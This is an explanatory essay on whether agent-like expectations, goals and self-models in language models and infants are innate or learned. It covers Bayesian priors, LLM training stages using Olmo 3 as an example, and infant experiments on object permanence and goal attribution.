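# Learned or built in: where language models get their expectations about agents, their goals and their models of themselves

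## The question and the terms it needs

An infant of five months has watched objects roll, fall and slide behind one another, and has watched people reach for things, but has read nothing. A base model is a neural network that developers have trained only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Its experience is close to the opposite of the infant's, since it has learned from text and has never seen or pushed a ball. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the collection supplied up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Someone reading day and night at an ordinary pace would need about thirty thousand years to read that much text.

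Infants and base language models both end up handling agents rather well. Infants in their first year seem to expect a reaching hand to go for a particular object. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story that the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. To continue a story like that sensibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

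Where do such expectations come from? Does a system that has them also get goals of its own, or a model of itself? Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over the human version. As Cain explains in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, a nativist about some body of knowledge holds that it belongs to the individual's initial state or develops from that state without input from the environment. An empiricist holds that the individual acquires it from experience. The dispute has practical importance for language models, because anyone who knew which part of training produces goal-directed behaviour could predict when a new model will show it.

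### What "agent-like prior" can mean

The phrase "agent-like prior" conflates three things a system may do: expect others to be agents, behave as an agent, or represent itself as one. Goal attribution is interpreting another's action as aimed at an outcome. Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to use its abilities to bring about a particular outcome, and to adjust when circumstances change. A self-model is information that a system has about itself and uses, such as what it is, what it tends to do, which outputs are its own, and what state it is in.

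A novelist who writes a convincing murderer has to know why the man wants his brother dead, where he would hide the knife, and which lie he would tell the police. If the detective turns up a day early, the novelist has to work out how the murderer's plan changes. None of this makes the novelist want to kill anybody. The novelist does want other things, such as to finish the book. Whether a language model has any counterpart to that wish is disputed.

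*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests whether a network trained only to predict text also learns to represent what kind of author wrote it. Andreas generated 10,000 short encyclopedia articles from three types of simulated author. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes another set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas then trained a small network to predict the articles, without labelling them by author type. A linear classifier recovered the author type from the network's internal state at an article's fifth token 98% of the time. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

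So the network could imitate any of the authors, but Andreas says it is "clearly not" an author itself, with beliefs to communicate, because it does not even keep to one view of its toy world from one sample to the next. Unprompted, it wrote 31% of its articles in line with the first set of beliefs and 33% in line with the second, and the remaining 36% fitted only the authors who believe everything. The experiment establishes that a network can model a believer without being one. It cannot settle what happens in a large model that learns from text full of plans, because the toy authors have beliefs but no plans.

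Goal-directedness can also occur without much goal attribution. Cain describes the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how agency evolved, which begins with lizard-like creatures that decide whether to strike at an insect and learn from the result. Such a creature pursues a goal without needing to attribute one to the insect. Tomasello's account also holds that human infants pursue goals from early on but start to monitor and revise their own past decisions only between the ages of three and four. If Tomasello is right, children act towards goals years before they develop at least one sophisticated kind of self-model.

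### What a prior is

A prior is what a learner expects before it sees the evidence in question. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let h be a hypothesis and d some data. Then

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / [sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over all hypotheses h′]

Here P(h) is the prior, the degree of belief in h before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that data if h were true. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior, the degree of belief in h after seeing it.

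Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives an example with two bags of jellybeans. Bag A holds four, two of them yellow, and bag B holds two, both yellow. A friend who is equally likely to choose either bag draws a yellow jellybean from one of them. The prior for B is 0.5, and the likelihood of drawing yellow is 1 for B and 0.5 for A, so the posterior for B is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. If the friend puts the bean back each time and draws yellow twice more from the same bag, the posterior rises to 0.80 and then to 0.89. A learner who started with a prior of 0.1 for B would reach only 0.47 after the same three draws, because the two learners' priors differ.

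The arithmetic is the same wherever the prior came from, so "prior" does not mean "innate". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a prior may reflect knowledge from other experiences, a general preference for simpler hypotheses, or innate constraints. Learners can also acquire their priors from data. The 0.67 after the first draw is a posterior, and it becomes the prior for the second draw. In the same way, whatever a language model has learned from text by the end of pretraining is its prior for everything that comes later.

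Bayes' rule can also describe goal attribution. The hypotheses are goals a person might have, and the data are the person's actions. The observer works out which goal would make those actions sensible, a calculation known as inverse planning. Nobody supposes that infants do this with explicit arithmetic. The rule describes the problem and its best solution. The encyclopedia's view is that a neural network that does well at such a problem is probably approximating that solution by some method of its own.

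### What can be built in

If the prior for a hypothesis is exactly zero, no amount of evidence will raise it, because the prior is multiplied and zero times anything is zero. The hypotheses must also be laid out in advance, and Perfors concludes from this that any learner is limited to the hypotheses it can represent. In the same way, an English typewriter with endless paper can produce *The Tempest* but never a poem in Cyrillic. The idea of a learner with nothing built in is therefore incoherent, but it is still an open question how much a given learner has built in, and of what kind.

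Nativists usually have built-in knowledge in mind. In Cain's summary, the psychologist Susan Carey holds that infants start with a concept of an object as something that continues to exist when nobody perceives it, and with the knowledge that objects move along continuous paths. Alison Gopnik, who is closer to the empiricists, also thinks infants have some innate starting theories, but she thinks experience soon overwrites them. A language model has more or less no built-in knowledge, because its weights start out as random numbers.

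Architecture is the design of the learner, and it can favour some conclusions without containing any facts. For example, *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) transferred the same biases about language into two network designs, an LSTM and a Transformer. The LSTM, which processes text one step at a time while keeping a running memory, acquired these biases much more readily than the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The biases came from a Bayesian model through training, so they are a designed prior, neither innate nor learned from ordinary text.

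Drives and rewards are distinct from beliefs. Bayes' rule yields beliefs, but two learners with the same beliefs can act in opposite ways if they want different things. An animal starts life with hunger and pain, and a reinforcement learner starts with a rule that its designers wrote for scoring its actions. Marks and colleagues point to networks that began from random weights, saw no human games, and still reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go. These networks started with almost no knowledge of good play, but their designers had built in a reward for winning. One could fairly describe such a system as learning everything from scratch or as an agent by design, depending on whether one is referring to its knowledge or its reward.

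### How developers make a language model

Training stages differ in what signal the model gets and in whether its own outputs affect its next inputs. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers have published the data and intermediate models for every stage.

In **pretraining**, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a document. The training program then computes a penalty, called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The next token always comes from the document, so the model's predictions don't affect what follows.

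**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers now show the model example conversations, and it learns to imitate the responses. The same kind of penalty applies, but only to the assistant's part of each conversation. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) states this explicitly in its training settings for the earlier OLMo 2. The smaller Olmo 3 Think model was trained on about 2.27 million examples, and other language models wrote most of the step-by-step reasoning in them. Only 290 of the prompts concern Olmo's own identity. The model still learns only from text it didn't write, so its own outputs don't affect its training.

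**Preference optimization (DPO).** Here the model gets two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred responses from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a far weaker model of the same family. The contrast carries information that imitation misses. When they simply trained a development version of Olmo 3 to imitate the preferred responses, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5; when they trained it on the pairs, the score rose to 72.9. Again the model's own outputs play no part. (A developer can draw the pairs from the model in training instead, and then they do.)

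In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, the Olmo 3 model learns for the first time from text it has written itself, called on-policy text. It makes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check scores each one. In mathematics, the check compares the answer with a reference answer. In programming, it runs the code against tests. Open-ended chat has no answer to verify, so another language model judges the attempts. Suppose two out of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

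Each token the model writes now becomes part of its input for the next one, and its successes and failures determine how its weights change. Still, it receives only one score per attempt before moving to another problem from the list. Developers also choose how far the model may move from where it started. The OLMo 2 settings include a small penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Ettinger and colleagues dropped that penalty for Olmo 3 to restrict the updates less.

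**Use in a loop with tools.** Finally, a developer can connect the model to a program that runs the search queries or code it writes and adds the results to the text the model sees next. The model's outputs then determine what it observes, much as an infant who pushes a cup sees where the cup goes. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so the model can adjust within a task but does not retain what it learned for the next one. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning inside the loop, which changes the weights, so that what the model learns carries over to later tasks. Olmo 3 Instruct first learned tool use by imitation, from SFT data that include recordings of another model, GPT-4.1-mini, looking things up in a database of scientific papers.

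### Why "text alone" is hard to test

The leading current models are poor evidence of what text alone can teach, because they also learn from images and go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. If such a model expects a cup behind a book to stay there, the expectation may have come from pictures. If it pursues a goal through forty rounds of tool use, it may have learned to do so from rewards. Text-only models are adequate for questions about physical objects, even after post-training (everything after pretraining), but evidence about goals has to come from base models, which have had no post-training.

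Even base models are less pure than the definition suggests. After the main training run, Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 another 100 billion tokens of "midtraining". The model still learned to predict the next token, but the text now included instructions with responses, and reasoning written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The developers designed some of this text to exercise skills they list as "self-awareness" and "goal management", roughly the ability to keep track of one's own problem-solving. A researcher who found signs of planning in the finished base model could not attribute them to human writing alone. The earlier checkpoints are public, so researchers can test the model as it was before midtraining. But ordinary web text also contains accounts of earlier chatbots, and Marks and colleagues think these already shape how newer assistants behave.

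### Three positions

The positions on where agent-like priors come from overlap somewhat. Reinforcement learning, for instance, combines a reward that designers fix in advance with experience the model gets by acting, so more than one position can claim it as an example.

- **Built-in structure:** A learner comes to understand agents, or to become one, only with the help of substantial knowledge, architecture or drives that were in place before learning began.
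- **Text prediction:** Predicting what people write is enough, because it forces a model to learn how people pursue goals and describe themselves, and later training mostly selects one such character, as Marks and colleagues' persona selection model has it.
- **Acting and feedback:** A system gets goals and a self-model of its own only when its outputs change what happens to it next and it learns from the results.

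## What the infant experiments found

Most of the evidence that humans might have built-in expectations about objects and agents comes from infants who cannot yet talk or crawl and, in some studies, cannot yet reach for a toy. Researchers can't ask them what they expect, so they measure how long the infants look.

In a violation-of-expectation test, researchers usually show an infant one event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. They commonly end this phase when looking time over three trials in a row has fallen to half of what it was over the first three. The infant then sees two new events in alternation. One is consistent with a principle, such as that solid things do not pass through each other, and the other violates it. An observer who can see the infant's face but not the stage records how long each look lasts. If infants look longer at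 the event that violates the principle, the researchers conclude that the infants expected the principle to hold.

Infants also look longer at events simply because they are new, and sometimes at familiar events they have not finished taking in. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, psychologists also disagree about whether a long look reflects surprise alone or a wish to explore and explain what happened. What a long look shows about an infant's expectations therefore depends largely on whether the experiment's design rules out novelty and familiarity as explanations.

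### Objects that go out of sight

The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that if someone covers a toy with a cloth, infants younger than about nine months do not try to lift the cloth, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for them an object out of sight no longer exists. But to get the toy, an infant has to lift the cloth and then grasp the toy, and infants only begin to combine actions in this way at about nine months. Younger infants might know where the toy is but be unable to organise the search.

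Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, took searching out of the test. Twenty-one infants with an average age of five months and 12 days watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, with nothing behind it. Once they were bored, the experimenters stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, it carried on through the full 180 degrees, and when it returned the box was standing there intact. (The trick used two identical stages and a one-way mirror.)

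The infants had already grown tired of the screen's full swing, so if they had forgotten about the box, they should have found the shorter swing more interesting. Instead they looked at the full swing, which the box should have made impossible, for about 25 seconds and at the shorter one for about 14. Another 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it, and showed no overall preference.

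Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, then tested younger infants. Twelve infants about four and a half months old looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible one for 17.7 seconds. Twelve others, who saw the same movements without a box, looked for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds, respectively.

At three and a half to four months the result was much less clear, and the evidence comes from only about half the infants. The first twenty showed no overall preference for the impossible event, but Baillargeon noticed that the nine who had habituated quickly did look longer at it than at the possible one (23.8 seconds against 14.7), while the eleven slower ones did not. Splitting a group after seeing its results is a risky way to find an effect, so she tested 24 more infants, this time with a Mr. Potato Head behind the screen.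 Again the quick half looked longer at the impossible event (22.0 seconds against 14.2), and the rest showed no reliable difference.

Baillargeon left open whether infants are born believing that objects persist or with a way of learning this from a few observations. By three months they have seen many things pass behind other things, including their own hands. The results do rule out learning that depends on coordinated searching, which develops months later.

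### Surprise or familiarity?

The sharpest criticism came from Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*. They proposed that infants compare the test event with the event they habituated to, and care nothing for whether it is possible. They wrote down a model in which both kinds of effect can occur:

looking time = L ± CS ± CB ± P

L is the general level of looking. CS is the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, CB is the effect of a change in whether the box is there, and P is the effect of impossibility. Each effect takes a plus sign if the change (or the impossibility) is present and a minus sign if it is absent. Infants who habituated to the full swing without a box should then look as follows:

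- impossible event: L − CS + CB + P
- possible event: L + CS + CB − P
- difference: 2P − 2CS

A positive difference can mean either that impossibility surprises infants (P is positive) or that infants prefer the swing they have already seen (P is zero and CS is negative). The original experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events, including the impossible one, and tested them all on four events. They concluded that familiarity and novelty explained the looking times and impossibility did not. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the first event three times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement than those who had seen it seven times.

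Baillargeon objected that starting with an impossible event might confuse infants. Yuko Munakata, another developmental psychologist, pointed to the control conditions, and the critics' own equation supports her argument. Neither test event in those conditions included a box, so CB and P cancel out and the difference should be −2CS. In Baillargeon's younger control group the difference was −1.1 seconds, which gives no sign of a preference for the familiar swing. In the infants who saw the box it was 11.5 seconds. By this calculation, nearly all of the effect comes from the event being impossible, although the equation assumes that the effects add up, and each group had only twelve infants.

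In *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000) dispute Baillargeon's interpretation, citing another laboratory's finding that infants prefer the full swing even without habituation. They argue that her statistical tests treated repeated looks by the same infant as more independent than they are. They also point out that infants took no longer to tire of the impossible event than of the possible one, which would be unexpected if the impossible event surprised them. Finally, they object to the timing in the 1985 study, in which the screen hid the box for 10 seconds out of 12 in the impossible event but 6 out of 8 in the possible one. An infant who just wanted to see the new box for four seconds therefore had to watch the impossible event for longer. Baillargeon had made these proportions almost equal in her 1987 study.

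The critics accept that most researchers now reject Piaget's conclusion that infants of this age represent nothing they cannot see. The disagreement is over what, if anything, young infants represent about a hidden object, and at what age. Newer methods have not settled it. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured pupil widening instead of looking time and found the expectation only in the 18-month-olds.

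### What infants treat as an agent

*When shapes are more than shapes* reports that, within days of birth, infants prefer to look at biological motion (the way a living body moves) and at simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. Newborns could have these preferences without any notion of an agent, just as a phone camera can detect faces without any notion of a person.

By five months, infants seem to have different expectations of objects that move by themselves. In 2005 Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon showed infants of that age a box that repeatedly moved by itself to one of two objects. The infants looked longer when the box later went to the other object, as though they had taken the first to be its goal. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* recounts a later finding by Luo and colleagues that five-month-olds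 were not surprised when a self-moving box reversed direction, stayed put when something hit it, or hung in mid-air. They were surprised when a box they had only seen a hand push did the same things.

Yet the same paper reviews several experiments in which self-started movement was neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to attribute a goal. *There's something inside* reports that infants show no surprise when a self-moving box turns out to be hollow, unless it has fur or other animal features, or a person has treated it as a social partner. Perhaps infants have one category for things that can move themselves and a narrower one for agents.

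Another possible cue is whether an object responds to the infant. In 1998 Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey showed 12-month-olds a strange object that beeped and flashed whenever they babbled or waved. When the object then turned to one side, the infants looked that way too, as they would with a person, even if the object had no face. They did not follow the turn of a faceless object that had not responded to them.

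Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, tested whether it is enough for infants to watch such an exchange between the object and somebody else. Infants of 12 to 13 months watched a furry brown object answer an experimenter with beeps. The beeps were the same in every condition, and only the experimenter's behaviour changed. Each group had 25 infants. The scores below are the time infants spent looking the way the object had turned, minus the time spent looking the other way.

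| What the experimenter did | Score in seconds |
|---|---|
| Chatted with the object, smiling | 2.56 (2.10 in a repeat with new infants) |
| Clapped hands at it playfully, smiling | 2.05 |
| Knocked two sticks together, looking at own hands | 0.07 |
| Knocked two sticks together, staring at the object | −0.49 |
| Sat silent, looking down | −0.20 (−0.40 in the repeat) |

Infants treated the object as an agent only when the exchange looked sociable, even though the object took its turn just as reliably with the sticks as in the conversation. The hand-clapping result is the least certain, because it disappears under two other common scoring methods. Beier and Carey suspect that infants apply looser standards when an object responds to them directly, since even a response to their leg kicks then seems to be enough.

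### What a reach is for

The psychologist Amanda Woodward published the classic test of goal attribution in 1998. An infant watches a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Then the toys swap places, and the person reaches either for the bear, now on the right, or for the ball, now on the left. Infants of six and nine months looked longer at the reach for the ball, even though the arm moved exactly as before. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

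Bayes' rule makes it clear what this design measures. Take two hypotheses: the person wants the bear, or the person wants to get to the spot on the left. During habituation the bear is always on the left, so both hypotheses predict every reach equally well:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(reaches | bear) / P(reaches | left) = prior odds × 1

Seeing fourteen reaches, or even fourteen hundred, would not change the odds between the two hypotheses, because both predict the same reaches. They make different predictions once the toys swap places, so the infant's reaction then shows which hypothesis it favoured before it came to the laboratory.

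The penalty used in pretraining also measures surprise. With base-2 logarithms (−log₂ p), the unit is the bit, and a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. Suppose an infant starts with a prior of 0.8 for object goals. A reach for the bear in its new place then has a probability of 0.8 and a surprise of 0.32 bits, while a reach for the ball has a probability of 0.2 and a surprise of 2.32 bits. With a flat prior of 0.5, either reach has a surprise of 1 bit. Nobody knows how to convert bits into seconds of looking, so these values predict only which event the infant will look at longer.

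Woodward tested whether the older infants were reacting to something simpler, such as which toy the arm draws attention to. She replaced the arm with a rod about the size of an arm for nine-month-olds and with a mechanical grasper for six-month-olds, and the effect vanished both times. It also vanished when a person's hand flopped back-first onto the toy. A later experiment by Yuyan Luo and Susan Johnson is even harder to explain by attention alone. When the person could not see the second toy during the first reaches, six-month-olds did not expect her to keep reaching for the first toy once she could see both.

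### Three-month-olds have an open mind

Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things, look equally long at both reaches in Woodward's test. They may not see reaching as aimed at anything, or they may see it as aimed at something but consider each object an equally likely goal. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because under either one the two reaches would be equally surprising.

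Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, told them apart by giving three-month-olds better evidence. They first repeated the ambiguous version with 20 infants, adding a bell and a change of colour whenever the hand touched a toy. The infants looked for 22.00 seconds at the reach for a different object and 22.02 seconds at the reach to a different place, so there was no sign of a preference for object goals.

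In the second experiment, the person reached for the same toy while it alternated between two places. The 24 infants then looked longer when he reached for a different toy (13.2 seconds) than when he reached for the old toy in a third place (9.5 seconds). In the third experiment, he always reached to the same place while two toys alternated there. Another 24 infants then looked longer when he reached to a new place (13.2 seconds) than when he reached to the old place for a toy he had never touched (7.3 seconds).

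No infant saw more than 14 reaches before the test, but even a few reaches can change a flat prior a lot. Suppose that people reach for the wrong thing one time in ten, and that the person still reaches for the bear after it moves to the middle. That reach has a probability of 0.9 if he wants the bear and 0.1 if he wants the spot on the left, so it turns even odds into 9 to 1 that he wants the bear. A reach for the ball at test now carries 2.47 bits and a reach for the bear 0.29. One informative reach has brought the infant with the flat prior to about where the infant with the 0.8 prior began.

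An infant might pass these tests just by noticing whatever stays the same, without considering goals. Woo and colleagues ran two more experiments to check this. In one, the person changed seats before the test, so reaching for either toy required a new arm movement. Infants still looked longer when he reached to a new place (15.0 seconds against 9.3), so they had not merely learned a movement. In the other, the person looked away and let the back of his hand drop onto the same toy in two places. The toy lit up as before and was just as constant, but infants now looked about equally long at a drop onto a different toy and a drop in a different place (11.4 and 11.6 seconds).

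This is fairly good evidence that the infants cared about whether the movement was deberate. It does not show which cue they used, because the person's gaze, the way his arm moved and the side of his hand all changed at once. A more general worry is that the first experiment was done in a laboratory before the pandemic, and the rest over video calls with a different actor. The difference between the first two experiments is also only just significant (p = 0.049), although other laboratories had already found the same lack of preference in three-month-olds.

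If the results hold, the abstract part of the prior appears first, and infants expect deliberate movements to have a goal before they can reach for things themselves. The more specific expectation, that people reach in order to get objects, appears between three and six months. Infants may learn it from watching other people or from starting to reach themselves. Even the abstract part need not be innate, because by three months infants have already spent time around people who act on purpose.

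### Taking the short way

Inverse planning needs a prior over goals and a likelihood, which is an estimate of what someone with a given goal would do. The natural assumption is that they will take the easiest route available, and in 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues tested whether 12-month-olds expect this. The infants watched a circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. After the barrier was removed, they looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it went straight across. As in the rotating-screen experiment, the familiar movement surprised them more. A simple preference for novelty would give the opposite result, but a preference for familiarity would give the same one.

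In 2019, Shari Liu and colleagues found something similar in three-month-olds, in a study that Woo and colleagues describe. Infants watched a person reach over a barrier toward a ball. When the barrier was gone, they expected a direct reach if the ball had lit up at the person's touch, but not if the hand had stopped short and the ball had lit up anyway. A simple preference for straight or curved paths is unlikely to explain this, because the arm could take the same paths in both versions. The infants seem to need evidence that an action achieves something before they expect it to be efficient.

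### What happened when many laboratories tried

Most of the experiments above had between 12 and 25 infants in each group, so chance could easily have affected their results. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, pools participants to get larger samples. Two of its projects concern agents, but neither repeated the rotating screen experiment or Woodward's reaching test.

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it back down. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, tried to replicate this result in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024). They tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis. The helper was chosen by 49.34% of infants. When the climber was replaced by an inanimate object,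 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance, or from the other. The result counts against an early liking for helpers, at least in this test, but infants could still understand that the climber wants to reach the top and not care who helps it.

The second project grew out of problems with a test of false belief. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds anticipate where a person will search for a ball by looking toward the place where she wrongly thinks it is. Their analysis included 20 children. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 160 children in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, and two of the original researchers took part. Ninety of the children were attentive enough to include in the analysis. On a practice trial, where the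 person had no false belief, only 49 of the 90 looked to the correct side. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side on the real test, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Because the children barely predicted the person's actions even on the practice trial, the test could not show what they thought about her beliefs.

Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, asked the easier question of whether people look ahead differently depending on whether an agent knows where something is. The 703 adults clearly did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, although toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated actions from the agent's goal. Toddlers this age may not track what others know, or they may track it but not show it in their eye movements in this task.

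The infant findings therefore deserve quite different amounts of trust.

| Standing | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Newborns prefer biological motion | Holds as a fact about attention only |
| Firm | Six-month-olds take a reach as aimed at an object | Many laboratories have repeated it, and the controls are good |
| Firm | One-year-olds expect agents to take efficient routes | Similar results with shapes and with people |
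| Disputed | Infants under six months expect hidden objects to persist | Familiarity may explain the rotating screen |
| Disputed | Self-propelled movement is enough to make something an agent | Results conflict |
| Disputed | Three-month-olds learn either kind of goal from a few reaches | Small samples from one research group |
| Failed | Infants prefer helpers to hinderers in the hill test | No preference among 567 infants |
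| Failed | Two-year-olds' eye movements reveal that they track false beliefs | The test does not reliably make them predict anything |

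## The case for built-in structure

Even three-month-olds have had time to learn from experience, so nativists supplement infant experiments with evidence from animals and a general argument about what any learner needs before it can learn.

### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has developed the most detailed version of this view. *What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2022) proposes at least six systems of core knowledge, which represent places, objects, number, the forms of living things, agents, and social beings. Spelke calls a system innate if it already works the first time an infant has an informative encounter with the things it represents. By this definition, innate knowledge could still form in the womb.

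Animals make the best test of built-in structure, because researchers can raise them in the dark. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff", a platform with a small drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other, both covered by glass. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side after a few days. Experience is unlikely to have taught them this, since the glass had always held them. The cliff tests depth perception, which Spelke distinguishes from core knowledge, but newly hatched chicks also seem to keep track of objects that go out of sight.

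Spelke also argues from the mistakes that different species share. Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel showed rats where food was in a rectangular room and then disoriented them. The rats searched at the right distance and direction from the walls but ignored obvious landmarks, such as a single white wall among black ones. When Linda Hermer and Spelke ran a similar experiment with 18-month-olds, the toddlers also ignored a brightly coloured wall, though they used such landmarks when they were not disoriented. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared successes are, because two different mechanisms could both find the food but are less likely to fail in the same odd way.

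The agent system also has limits. Newborns look at a hen's biological motion for as long as they look at a human's. Before about ten months, infants show no surprise when someone responds to a friendly remark by turning away from the speaker. Spelke concludes that infants start with an evolutionarily old, general system for agents and use it to learn what people in particular look like and want. She cites as one example the three-month-olds who worked out a person's goal from a few reaches.

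It is harder to show that core systems guide later learning. Adults with damage to the brain area for approximate number have trouble with arithmetic, but preschool games that exercised only the approximate number system did not improve children's school mathematics in the long run. Spelke's case for innateness is also weaker for agents than for finding one's way around a place. She considers the evidence clearest for places and describes the agent system as "at least partly innate".

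Core knowledge might also matter for self-models. In a commentary on Spelke's book, Berke and Jara-Ettinger suggest that it helps a mind learn about itself as well as the world. For example, if an object seems to flicker, a learner that assumes objects do not blink in and out of existence could attribute the flicker to its own eyesight.

### Why some bias must come first

Suppose a learner has to predict ten events, each with two possible outcomes. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules for how all ten will turn out. After seven events, eight of these rules still fit what the learner has seen. Four of the eight predict one outcome for the next event and four predict the other, so a learner that treats all rules alike can still only guess. To do better, it must favour some rules over others before it sees the evidence.

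The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent advocate of innate structure in AI, cites David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). According to the theorem, no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A learner can therefore do well on some problems only by having assumptions that suit them.

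The argument proves that a learner needs some bias, but not that the bias must be about objects or agents. A preference for short rules would break the tie between the eight, and so would an assumption that similar events turn out similarly. Language models have general biases like these. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that the Transformer's attention heads, which let the model draw on relevant earlier words, considerably structure how it learns. The success of deep learning therefore does not prove that a blank slate can learn. But attention is not specific to agents, and engineers also use it for images and proteins.

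To show that learners have a built-in bias about agents, and not just some built-in bias, nativists need a premise about how little the learner has experienced. In the poverty of the stimulus argument, as Cain sets it out, knowledge must be innate if it routinely appears before the child could plausibly have had the experiences needed to learn it. But how much experience is needed depends on how good the learner is, and nobody knows how much a very good learner could learn from three months of watching people.

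Evolution provides a further reason to expect built-in knowledge, because learning takes time and some mistakes are fatal. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which is better off with a few reliable instincts than having to learn by trial and error. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has revived John Locke's objection that a theory with both innate knowledge and learning is less simple than one with learning alone. Cain replies that spiders do not learn to spin webs, so a mind with only general learning would be an odd exception in nature.

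### Working backwards from actions to goals

Built-in knowledge of agents could be a list of cues, such as "anyone who blocks another's path is bad", or a way of representing what agents want and believe. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) shows how quickly a list of cues becomes unmanageable. If A is heading for a box and B gets in the way, B seems to be hindering A. But if the box holds something harmful that A does not know about, B is protecting A. If A knows and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. The list needs another exception for each new case, whereas an observer who represents what A wants and believes can handle them all in the same way.

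Inverse planning does this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each goal and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), comes from the assumption that agents take roughly efficient routes to their goals.

In this example, a person stands in the middle of an open grid and can step up, down, left or right. A bear is two squares up and two to the right, and a ball is two squares up and two to the left. "Roughly efficient" here means that any step towards the goal is four times as likely as any step away from it. At each point in the example, two of the four steps lead towards the goal and two lead away, so each step towards it has a probability of 0.4 and each step away has a probability of 0.1. The observer starts with no opinion about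 which object is the goal, and the person goes up once and right twice.

| Step | Probability if the goal is the bear | Probability if the goal is the ball | Observer's belief in the bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving | | | 0.50 |
| Up | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.94 |

The first step leads towards both toys, so the observer learns nothing from it. The step to the right would also have been uninformative if walls had blocked every other direction, because it would have had a probability of 1 under either goal. Models of this kind can also include how much an agent values each goal. An agent that climbs a high wall for one thing and only a low one for another presumably values the first more, and Spelke describes an experiment in which ten-month-olds seem to expect this.

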